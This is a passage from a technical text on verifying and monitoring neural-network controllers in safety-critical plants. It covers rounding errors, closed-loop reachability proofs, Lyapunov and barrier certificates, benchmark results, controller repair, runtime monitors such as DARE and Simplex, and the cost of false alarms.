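Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but chips round their results. In exact arithmetic, the clipping controller outputs y = 1 for every x of 1 or more. Suppose it receives a pressure in pascals, and x is 100,000,000. Near that value, the usual 32-bit format can store only multiples of 8, so the chip rounds x − 1 back to 100,000,000. Subtracting that from x gives 0, so the controller outputs its minimum command instead of its maximum.

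With sensibly scaled inputs, the errors are small enough to allow for. If a unit adds 64 products whose sizes total 100, rounding can shift the sum by at most about

64 × 100 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0004

in whatever order the chip adds them. Later layers may amplify this error. Engineers could therefore prove that the pump's score exceeds 3.01 instead of 3, and show separately that the chip's total error stays below 0.01.

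The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so a proof with a margin close to the rounding error deserves little trust. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding, but their 2026 description limits this claim to calculations on an ordinary processor.

Rounding has also made it unclear what counts as a correct answer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its limits exactly. If its output met the conditions for a violation only to within 10⁻⁴, the verifier kept its points, but the counterexample could not invalidate another verifier's proof. The organisers concede that how borderline cases are classified still depends on the software that runs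 the network.

A proof about a trained network may not hold after compilation, which translates the network into code for the controller's chip. Compilation may merge operations or change their order, and converting the weights to 8-bit integers produces a different network. A proof for the original file doesn't cover the integer version, so engineers should verify that version or bound the difference between the two. Proofs also assume that the chip works, and a flipped bit in a stored weight can invalidate them.

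### Requirements that nobody can write down

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, the requirement might be that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in front of it. No one can use limits on pixel values to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

Researchers often verify instead that the network's answer is stable under small changes to recorded pictures. This does not show how the network will respond to a pedestrian in a new pose. In a benchmark based on indoor scenes, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best verifiers solved 99 of its 100 problems.

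Another approach puts a second network, which generates pictures, in front of the controller. One benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so a verifier has to handle four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, so if it never learned to draw snow or low sun, they don't show how the controller would respond to either.

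The pump's readings are easier to describe, though a box isn't always enough. In a slow loss of flow, each reading is slightly lower than the one before. A box that allows readings between 80% and 100% of normal flow also contains steady and rising flows, for which the pump should stay off. The competition's older format for writing requirements could not express linear relations between readings, but the version introduced in 2026 can. It can also express requirements that compare two runs of one network, for example that a lower flow reading never cancels a start command.

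If engineers prove that the pump's network handles every fast loss of flow and every case of rising temperature, the PFD from model error falls only from 0.0050 to 0.0048, because the slow losses remain. If they can also describe slow losses precisely, a verifier may find, within seconds, one that the network misses. But they could use the same description to add a rule for slow losses to the trip logic, and would no longer need the network for them.

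## What can be proved about the network and the plant together?

The plant can become unsafe even if the network gives the right command at every step. Suppose engineers have proved that the network commands the pump to start whenever the coolant is hot and the flow is low. If the temperature is rising by 0.5°C per second and the pump needs 30 seconds to reach full flow, the coolant may get up to 15°C hotter after the command. Whether the coolant stays within its temperature limit depends on the plant, so a proof of safety has to cover the plant as well as the network.

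The clipping controller from the previous section can serve as an example. Its command y equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher x. Let x measure how far a plant has strayed from normal. It is never negative, and it grows by 20% per step unless the controller pushes it back:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5y(x)

Here x⁺ is the value of x one step later, and the requirement is that x never exceeds 2. If x starts at 2.6, the controller gives its maximum command, but x still rises to 2.62, 2.644 and 2.673. At 2.5 the growth and the command cancel out, and below that x shrinks towards zero. A proof about this loop can therefore hold only for a stated set of starting values, such as 0 to 2.

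### Following a set of states through the loop

Closed-loop reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from the given starting states. At each step, it passes the current set of states through the controller and the plant to get the next set.

The simplest version handles the controller and the plant separately. For x between 0 and 2, the command lies between 0 and 1 and 1.2x lies between 0 and 2.4, so x⁺ lies in [−0.5, 2.4]. The result is a false alarm because x⁺ could reach 2.4 only if the command were 0 at x = 2, where the controller's command is 1.

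Li and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the verifier the controller and the plant as one formula. For the example, that formula is

x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.5 ReLU(x − 1)

Between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0 and at most x/2. Therefore

0.7x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.95x

and x⁺ lies in [0, 1.9], which is the exact range. Since [0, 1.9] is inside [0, 2], x never leaves [0, 2].

Small losses of precision accumulate over many steps. If the separate calculation continues for ten steps, its upper limit reaches 12.4, while the true maximum has fallen to 0.24. In two or more dimensions, enclosing the states in boxes loses further precision. For example, if a square set of states turns by 45° at every step without growing, an upright box around it must be √2 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new box at every step, the set appears 32 times as wide after ten steps.

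Zonotopes can turn with the states. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. The starting set in the example is x = 1 + ε, with ε as the factor. One step through the loop gives

x⁺ = 0.825 + 0.95ε + 0.125η

where the new factor η allows for the bend in the unstable ReLU unit. The range is [−0.25, 1.9], which is slightly too wide at the bottom but enough to prove the requirement. Every unstable unit adds another factor at every step, so most tools merge factors from time to time and lose some precision.

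A Taylor model follows curved sets more closely. It is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating with these models. Multiplying two models scales each remainder by the range of the other polynomial. If both polynomials lie between −1 and 1 and both remainders are ±0.01, the product has a remainder of ±0.0201, about twice as large as either original.

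Le and colleagues apply Taylor models to a controller that has no network. It chooses each command by taking a few steps of gradient descent on a predicted cost, a method related to the model predictive control that CERN's cooling-tower network imitates. They treat every descent step as a step of the system, so five seconds of balancing a pole on a cart becomes 50 control steps, each with eight descent steps. The numerator of a single component of the gradient has 31,158 terms. A small network is a much simpler formula, so replacing an optimiser with a network may make a control loop easier to verify.

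### Proofs for a limited time and for all time

Suppose the limit in the example were 3 instead of 2, and x started at 2.6. After five steps x is 2.75, so a proof covering five steps would succeed. That proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the system is safe to run for longer, and x passes 3 at the ninth step.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, guarantee safety for an unlimited number of steps when the set of states for one step lies entirely inside the set for the step before and no state up to that point was unsafe. Later steps then can't add any new states. The example meets this condition after a single step. For a real plant, they also require that the states between two controller updates are safe, because a temperature could cross its limit and return before the controller reads it again.

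A failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the computed sets of reachable states are usually too large. More computing helps, but Kresse and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable in sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that makes an unlimited guarantee checkable in one step. A Lyapunov function V works like a store of energy that the controller keeps draining. Li and colleagues state the conditions for a system that moves in steps:

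V = 0 at the target state, and V > 0 everywhere else

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ above 0

The example meets both with V(x) = x and κ = 0.05, because x⁺ is at most 0.95x. If x starts at 2, this guarantees that it falls below 0.1 within 59 steps, although it actually takes 13.

The conditions have to hold in a region that the system can't leave. In two or more dimensions that region, where V is below some level ρ, usually has a curved boundary, while α,β-CROWN checks boxes. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove, for every state in a surrounding box, that

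either V falls as required and the next state is in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ

If the box runs from 0 to 3 and ρ = 2, the state 2.6 passes the check even though V is rising there, because V is above 2. A check that required V to fall throughout the box would have failed, although the certificate is valid for every starting state below 2.

A plant that moves continuously is harder to certify. The verifier has to bound the slope of V in every direction as well as its value, and show that the plant cannot leave through the sides of the box. It also has to exclude a small area around the target, where V is too close to zero, so the proof shows only that the plant enters that area, not that it settles exactly on the target.

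A barrier certificate shows only that the system stays out of danger. It uses a function h that is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side, with the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −αh, wherever h ≥ 0

For a coolant that must stay below 60°C, h could be 60 minus the temperature. If α is 0.1 per second, the temperature may rise by at most 1°C per second at 50°C, by 0.1°C per second at 59°C, and not at all at 60°C. This condition suits a safety requirement better than a Lyapunov function does, because a coolant that varies between 20°C and 50°C indefinitely is safe even though it never settles at a target temperature. A control barrier function shows that some available command meets the condition, but engineers still have to prove that the network gives such a command.

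### Training a network to propose the certificate

Nobody can guess a good V for a drone as easily as for the example, so engineers often train a second network to represent it. A common method alternates between training and checking:

1. Train V, and often the controller with it, on sampled states until the conditions hold at those states. The form of V can guarantee that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere.
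2. Have the verifier look for a state where V doesn't fall fast enough.
3. Add any such states to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves the condition for the whole box.

The training does not have to be trusted, because a badly trained V fails the check. But the loop may never reach step 4. Li and colleagues write that this method typically needs a specially designed starting point and that the resulting networks may be hard to verify.

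They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's own bounds. It divides the box into pieces and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which each piece meets the condition. If the bound is negative, the training adjusts the weights to raise it. If that doesn't work, it splits the piece further. In a two-dimensional model of a drone, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

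### Working backwards from the failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states to compute every starting state that can lead to them. In the example with a limit of 3, starting states of about 2.70 or above reach the limit within five steps, and those of about 2.51 or above reach it within twenty. With unlimited time, every starting state above 2.5 reaches it. The engineer gets a map of safe and unsafe starting states, and doesn't have to propose a starting set first.

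The method assigns each state x and time t a value, which is the smallest margin to failure that will occur from then until the end time T:

value(x, t) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest margin between t and T

If a state's value is zero or less, a failure can't be ruled out. A partial differential equation links each state's value to the values of neighbouring states, and a program usually solves it backwards in time on a grid.

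The grid limits the method to a few dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables need a million points and six need 10¹². At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid takes four terabytes for one moment in time. A drone with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points. Some programs train a network to approximate the values instead, but then that network needs to be verified too.

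In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), Lin, Pinto and Bansal apply the method to controllers that don't know the true state. They treat the sensors, state estimator, fixed controller and plant as one system whose only inputs are disturbances and estimation error, and they assume the worst possible values of both. If the controller is a network, they first use a verifier to bound its commands over all estimates the error allows. They then assume the worst command within those bounds, which is safe but may be pessimistic.

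One of Lin and colleagues' cases is an aircraft that follows a taxiway centre line at 5 m/s, with three state variables and a camera network that estimates its position and heading. The proof needs only a limit on the error in these estimates, which avoids having to describe every possible picture. They argue that this loses no generality, since the limit can always be made large enough to cover all errors met in use. That is right in principle, but somebody has to find the limit by testing the camera network on pictures, and the proof no longer applies if even one picture produces a larger error.

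Some control loops tolerate large estimation errors. In the clipping example, the sensor can read up to 1.2 too low without x leaving [0, 2]. With that error at x = 2, the controller receives a reading of 0.8 and applies an input of 0.8, which gives x⁺ = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly exercise in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks and the same hardware. One of its categories covers plants with network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of that category, which had four tools and twelve benchmarks. The table gives some of the results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses a curved variety of zonotope.

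| Plant | State variables | Units in the network | Time covered | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Proved | 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved | 33.4 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved | 411.6 s |
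| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | Unsolved | 95.0 s |

CORA solved 21 of its 23 problems, with 14 proofs and 7 violations. The number of state variables was a poor guide to difficulty. CORA solved the quadrotor problem, which has twelve, in about 33 seconds, but failed on the spacecraft problem, which has four, because the computed set grew out of control, although simulated runs looked stable. Some of the spacecraft's starting states are also within 2% of its speed limit, so a slight overestimate would cause a false alarm. For the robot, training mattered more than size, and the robust controller, trained on sets of states instead of single points, was about 180 times faster to verify.

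The starting sets are small. For the unicycle, the two position coordinates each vary by 0.05, and the heading and speed by 0.01. Covering a 10 by 10 area with every heading and speeds from 0 to 3 would require about 7.5 billion sets of that size. At eight seconds each, the proofs would take roughly 1,900 years of computing, though larger sets may also be provable. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a cart holds only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in all four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its original volume.

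A benchmark based on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues climb and descent advice, shows how much a safety proof can depend on the pilot's response. Nine small networks choose the advice, and pilots may follow it with different accelerations. The requirement covers all of the pilot's choices over ten steps, but tools may simplify the problem by assuming the pilot always makes the same one. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the tool CORA proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates. With the same networks, it proved safety for only one when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together.

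One of the other tools, immrax, treats every controller as if it acted continuously, but most of the benchmark controllers update their commands at intervals. Its proofs for those controllers therefore apply to slightly different systems, and an engineer would have to show separately that the delay between updates does no harm.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network has memory, so the same readings can produce different commands at different times, and the proof has to track that memory as part of the state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for such loops with hybrid zonotopes. These extend ordinary zonotopes with factors that can only be −1 or 1, and each factor can record whether one ReLU unit is off or on.

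Exact analysis takes more computation as the number of unstable units grows. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap the number of on/off factors, and they assign those factors to the units whose linear approximations would enclose the largest triangles. For a unit whose input runs from −a to b, the triangle's area is ab/2. The area is 0.5 for an input between −1 and 1, but only 0.01 for one between −0.01 and 2, so approximating the second unit adds little error.

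Two assumptions limit what "exact" means here. The first is that a recurrent network represents the plant, so the sets are exact for that network but not for the real plant. The second is that the memory starts at zero, whereas a controller that has been processing data from normal operation for months will have other values in its memory when an emergency begins. Zhang and Xu say the method extends easily to other starting values, but an engineer would have to work out which ones can occur.

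### Repairing the controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails because of a real fault, blocking the last unsafe command may be too late. In the example with a limit of 3, if the controller wrongly gives a command of 0 when x is 2.4, x rises to 2.88. Even with the maximum command from then on, x reaches 2.96 and then 3.05. The only useful repair is at x = 2.4, two steps before the last safe state, where changing the command from 0 to 1 brings x down to 2.38.

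Kresse and colleagues automate this search in a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each:

1. Compute the reachable sets forwards until some set is about to become unsafe.
2. Look for another command that avoids the danger. If there is none, go back one step and look for a command that stays safe for one step longer.
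3. Combine the changes, since two different dangers may call for different commands in the same cell.
4. Change the commands in those cells, then resume the proof from the earliest step affected.

The procedure provably ends, and any controller it certifies is provably safe for the modelled plant. It repaired controllers for a car following another, a docking spacecraft and a car moving in two dimensions. The method doesn't apply directly to an ordinary network, which has no cells to edit. Because the method works with over-estimated sets, it may also change a command that was safe.

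The main advantage of a local repair over retraining is that it changes nothing outside the edited cells. A recorded demand that never enters an edited cell must produce the same commands as before, so the earlier evidence for such demands remains valid.

### If the plant model is wrong

The most serious objection to all these proofs is that the real plant may not follow the equations they assume. In the example, if x actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, it rises from 2 to 2.1 and leaves the set it was proved to stay in. The benchmarks barely address this objection. Only the unicycle benchmark includes an error term in its equations of motion, and that term is at most 0.0001. The quadrotor benchmark has no wind.

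Engineers can include the error in the proof as a disturbance w:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5y(x) + w

Li and colleagues show that the system stays in the region where V is at most ρ if V(x⁺) is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + w and w never exceeds κρ. In the example κ is 0.05 and ρ is 2, so the loop can absorb a disturbance of up to 0.1 at every step. That covers a growth rate of up to 25%, or an actuator that has lost a fifth of its strength, but not both at once. The limit is sharp, since under a constant disturbance of 0.11, x rises from 2 to 2.01, then to 2.022, and keeps growing.

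This answers the objection only if the bound on w is true. A finite set of measurements can't establish a maximum, but it can support a probability. If every start in the proved set is safe as long as the model error stays within its bound, then

P(failure) ≤ P(start outside the proved set) + P(model error exceeds its bound)

Suppose engineers compare the model with the plant in n independent runs and take the largest error as the bound. If the next run comes from the same conditions, the chance that its error exceeds the bound is at most 1/(n + 1), averaged over the sets of n runs they might have obtained. After 999 runs, that limit is one in a thousand. But to be 95% confident that the bound from their own runs meets this limit, they need 2,995 runs, the same number as in a direct test.

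The proof also lets engineers use the size of the model's errors as evidence. A direct test records that the network handled a demand, whereas comparing the model with the plant might show that the model error never exceeded 0.02 when the loop can tolerate 0.1. If engineers know from the physics what causes these errors and how large they can become, a fivefold margin is much stronger evidence than the number of runs alone. The margin is weaker evidence if all the runs took place in normal operation, because a model fitted to a cool plant with steady flow may be wrong in the emergency that the safety function is meant to handle.

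## How can errors be detected while the controller runs?

Tests and proofs miss some model errors, and a plant can deviate from the assumptions used in those tests and proofs. A runtime monitor with a fallback, such as the pump's trip logic, can catch some of these errors during operation.

The equivalent of diagnostic coverage for model errors is the share m that the monitor catches in time, which the earlier calculation for the pump simply assumed to be 0.9:

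m = ∫_D c(x) p(x) dx / ∫_D p(x) dx

D is again the set of readings on which the network wrongly leaves the pump off, and p(x) is the operating profile for demands. The new term c(x) is the probability that the monitor rejects the output for readings x and the fallback then prevents the harm. An alarm counts as a miss if it comes too late or if the trip logic that takes over the pump misses the same demand.

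### Coverage depends on which errors the monitor meets

Real model errors are too rare to wait for, so engineers often test a monitor on errors they create. This can overstate m badly. Suppose a monitor catches 10% of the slow losses of flow that the pump's network misses, and 99% of its other misses. If engineers force a wrong command on randomly chosen demands, only 0.8% of which are slow losses, they measure a coverage of 98%. But slow losses make up 96% of the network's real misses, so the coverage in service is only 14%. The monitor reduces the probability of failure on demand from 0.0050 to 0.0043, whereas engineers would calculate a reduction to 0.00009 from the test result.

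In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They tried three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of the approach the system was designed for. The second checks four properties of the picture, such as brightness, against their ranges in the training data. The third compares values inside the network with those it produces when it is right. On 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that were not used in training, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

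| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among the rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting pictures at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors did hardly better than chance. When Dario and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, the monitor of picture properties caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every picture, including the 68% that the network still got right at the lowest noise level. Measuring coverage only on noisy pictures would therefore give 100%, five times the figure for ordinary pictures.

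Noise had the opposite effect on the monitor that reads values inside the network. It caught 12% of the errors at the lowest noise level and 6% at the highest, where the network was wrong on 82% of pictures. The noise probably distorted both the network's answer and the values the monitor relies on.

Coverage can also change even if the monitor stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved a learned driving controller at five stages of its training and ran each version on 2,400 simulated trips. They then replayed the trips with a monitor that measures distances with a laser scanner and brakes before a collision. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

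| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better, but the car as a whole was less safe with it. Training had mostly removed the crashes that the monitor could prevent. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all four traffic conditions. These cars crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only to show that the effect can occur. Because it can, engineers can't rely on an old value of m for a retrained network without measuring it again.

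### Four kinds of monitor

A monitor can check the network's output against fixed limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes such a monitor for an aircraft flying in formation. If the network's command keeps the aircraft inside a geofence (a boundary around the permitted airspace) and clear of other aircraft, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest safe command. Engineers can verify rules like these. But the pump's network has only two commands, and "leave off" is nearly always acceptable. A useful limit would have to define when leaving the pump off is unacceptable, and such a rule would be trip logic.

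The usual way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to measure their distance from the training data. This can detect a drifting sensor or river water warmer than any in the training examples, but not errors on familiar inputs. The pump's slow losses may well be familiar, because each reading looks much like normal operation with a little dirt on the flow meter, and the training data contain thousands of examples of that labelled "leave off".

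Disagreement between two models reveals an error that only one of them makes. In the earlier example with a few hard demands, when one network missed a demand, the other also missed it with probability 0.49. Comparing their commands would therefore catch only about 51% of the misses. Models can also disagree when neither is wrong, since two self-driving networks can choose different but equally safe paths. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević discuss such false positives in pairs where one channel drives and the other checks it.

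*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a trained monitor that takes the same inputs as the network and predicts how risky the network's output is. If a fault in the pump's flow meter leaves no sign of a leak in those inputs, the monitor can't detect the leak either.

The remaining approach predicts whether the plant is heading for an unsafe state, without checking whether the network is right. NASA has long worked on this for fighter aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* outlines a ground-collision avoidance system that predicts escape trajectories, determines whether the aircraft needs to evade and, if so, flies the evasive maneuver. The system works the same way whether a pilot or a network put the aircraft in danger.

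| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | Forbidden commands | Wrong commands within the limits |
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar readings, sensor drift | Errors on familiar readings |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that one model makes alone | Errors that the models share |
| Prediction of unsafe states | Any error that visibly moves the plant towards danger | Errors hidden by faulty sensors or a wrong plant model |

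Prediction looks like the most promising way to detect the pump's slow losses, because a slow loss eventually raises the temperature even if the network has learned to ignore it.

### DARE, a monitor based on training data

Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), which scores each output by how close it is to the training data. They tested it on the network from the drift example in the discussion of proof tests, which estimates the temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel. The estimate feeds into a control system for a simulated version of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, so a wrong estimate could lead to a wrong action even though the network isn't the controller.

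DARE works like this:

1. Combine the current coolant flow, the coolant temperature and the network's own estimate of the fuel temperature into one point.
2. Find the nearest training points, three in this study. Each contains a flow, a coolant temperature and the simulated fuel temperature that goes with them.
3. Divide the difference in each quantity by an "interpolation length" that the engineer chooses, and combine the results into one distance s, the square root of the sum of their squares. The closeness to that training point is 0.2^(2s).
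4. Average the three values and multiply by the network's success rate on its training data, which the study sets to 1. Accept the estimate if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose the interpolation length is 20°C and the three nearest points differ only in coolant temperature, by 1, 2 and 6°C. Their closeness values are 0.85, 0.72 and 0.38, which average 0.65, so DARE accepts the estimate.

DARE compares both the network's inputs and its estimate with the training data, so it can detect an implausible estimate even when the inputs are familiar. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of a flow of 350 kg/s with coolant at 520°C, which is well within the training data. If the network estimated a fuel temperature of 690°C, the score would still be zero, because no training point near those readings had such hot fuel.

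The training data came from 125 simulated losses of flow, in which one coolant pump slowed while another sped up to compensate. Each test set had 255 such events with 2,000 time steps each, or 510,000 estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10°C. In the set that resembled the training data, about 80,000 estimates were wrong. DARE rejected all of them, but it also rejected 46,227 (10.8%) of the correct estimates.

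That is an excellent result, but it is weaker evidence than 510,000 independent trials would be, because successive time steps are nearly identical. It is better to count the 255 events. If they are a random sample of similar events, the absence of accepted errors among them shows with 95% confidence that DARE would accept an error in at most about 1.2% of events.

The results for less familiar conditions are harder to interpret because the study's numbers conflict. For fuel hotter than in training, one table lists no wrong estimates and another lists 108,590, so this set can't show how well DARE detects errors. For colder fuel, two tables list 121,195 wrong estimates, but the unfiltered network's perfect performance score implies that there were none. DARE accepted only 32% of all estimates with hotter fuel and 41% with colder fuel, so it does become much stricter outside the training data,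 whether or not the network still works there.

In one event with a drifting temperature sensor, DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong estimates but also 376 of the 691 correct ones (54%). A control system that relied on DARE's output would have lost more than half of the correct estimates during an emergency.

The interpolation lengths control the trade-off between rejecting correct estimates and accepting wrong ones. For one event from the familiar set, lengths of 5 kg/s and 5°C rejected 31.5% of the correct estimates, while lengths of 20 kg/s and 20°C rejected 9.8%. Neither setting accepted a wrong estimate. Shorthill and colleagues then searched for the lengths that rejected the fewest correct estimates in the training set while accepting no wrong ones. On the familiar test set, these tuned lengths rejected only 6.8% of the correct estimates, but DARE now accepted some wrong ones. The text gives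 the number as about 500, whereas the 2% rate in a table would mean roughly 8,000. These counts correspond to coverage of more than 99% and about 90%, respectively. Shorthill and colleagues recommend choosing the lengths on engineering grounds, with some margin, instead of tuning them to reject as few correct estimates as possible.

DARE would be harder to apply to the pump's network, which has 20 inputs. If one input differs from a training point by a tenth of its interpolation length, the closeness is 0.72. If all 20 do, s is 0.45 and the closeness falls to 0.24, so DARE would reject readings that each look ordinary. Longer interpolation lengths would fix this but also admit readings that differ a lot in one input. DARE also works only on networks without memory.

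### Simplex and the last moment to switch

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, a simple verified one and a monitor. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they ran. The simple controller has to keep the plant safe but doesn't have to perform as well as the unverified one. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

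The arrangement works only if the switch comes while the simple controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. The monitor may pass on the network's command u in state x only if

f(x, u) is in R

for every disturbance that the design allows for, where f gives the next state of the plant. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once. In the earlier clipping example with a limit of 3, R runs from 0 to 2.5, and a wrong command of 0 at x = 2.4 takes the plant out of it. A monitor that checks the command before it takes effect can block it. A monitor that sees only the state has to allow for the worst command, and must switch once x exceeds 2.5/1.2 = 2.08.

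In the earlier pump example, the coolant heats up by 0.5°C per second, or 15°C before the pump reaches full flow, so the pump must start by 45°C to stay within the 60°C limit. If the monitor needs ten seconds to confirm an alarm, it has to react by the time the coolant reaches 40°C. If the temperature also rises twice as fast, the monitor has to react by 20°C, which is below the normal 30°C, so no temperature threshold can work and the monitor has to measure the flow instead.

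Engineers can calculate R in advance for simple plants. For others, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability, in which the monitor has a limited time before each command to compute where the plant could go next. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In its simulations, networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This helps when nobody can verify the fallback in advance, but the plant's safety then depends on the checks and the plant model they use.

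After a switch to the fallback controller, somebody has to decide when the network may take over again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) automates this decision and retrains the network online to remove the fault that caused the switch. Retraining in service would invalidate most of the evidence from earlier tests and proofs. For a safety function, it seems wiser to leave the fallback in control until engineers have examined the fault.

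### Alarms that come too late to help

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured in *RESCUE* how often recovery was still possible. They ran simulated robot arms under learned controllers, saved the complete state every few steps, and restarted from the saved states 128,340 times to test different responses. In one group of 66 failed tasks, 14 had a saved state from which the robot would still succeed at least half the time by simply carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery (stop, release the object where necessary, pull back).

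With these two responses, even a perfect monitor would have had no good time to raise the alarm in the other 32 failures. The scripted recovery also made outcomes worse in some other conditions. A better fallback can therefore improve m as much as a better detector, as long as engineers test the fallback on the same failures.

### What trials on aircraft can show

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a July 2023 test in which controllers trained by reinforcement learning flew an XQ-58A, a large military drone, after a hazard analysis. A flight like this shows that a learned controller can fly the aircraft, but it provides little evidence about what share of dangerous errors a monitor would catch unless the controller makes such errors during the flight.

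In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer reports a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, in which a network with defects taxied an aircraft under several different monitors. The architecture kept the system safe despite the defects, but this result is qualitative and doesn't give a figure for coverage.

Engineers need many errors to establish a monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches. Even if the monitor catches every error in a test, the test must include at least 29 independent errors to support a claim of coverage above 90% with 95% confidence. A SIL 1 claim requires the same number of failure-free demands. The pump's network misses one demand in 200, so collecting 29 real misses would take about 5,800 demands. Planting defects is much quicker, but, as with the failure regions planted to check a search, the result may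 not carry over to the network's own errors. The best compromise is probably to collect real misses in simulation and repeat them on a test rig with the monitor running.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm matters little if the fallback is harmless. When the pump's monitor wrongly rejects an output, trip logic takes over and leaves the pump off as long as the readings are within their limits. The plant temporarily loses only the network's extra protection.

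The calculation changes if the monitor shuts down the whole plant. Let d be the rate of demands, p the network's miss probability, n the number of readings a year, f the false alarm rate per reading, and r the probability that a needless shutdown leads to an accident as serious as the one the monitor should prevent. The monitor reduces the total risk only if

d × p × m > n × f × r

With one demand every ten years, p = 0.005 and m = 0.9, the left side is 0.00045 a year. Suppose the monitor checks one reading a minute, its false alarms are independent, and one shutdown in 10,000 goes badly wrong, perhaps through thermal stress or a mistake during the restart. The false alarm rate then has to stay below about nine in a million readings. DARE's rate of 10.8% is more than ten thousand times that limit.

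Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the rate of false alarms, but less than it seems to, because false alarms, like errors, persist from one reading to the next. With one reading a minute, waiting for a third alarm also delays the response by two minutes, during which the coolant in the example could heat up by 60°C.

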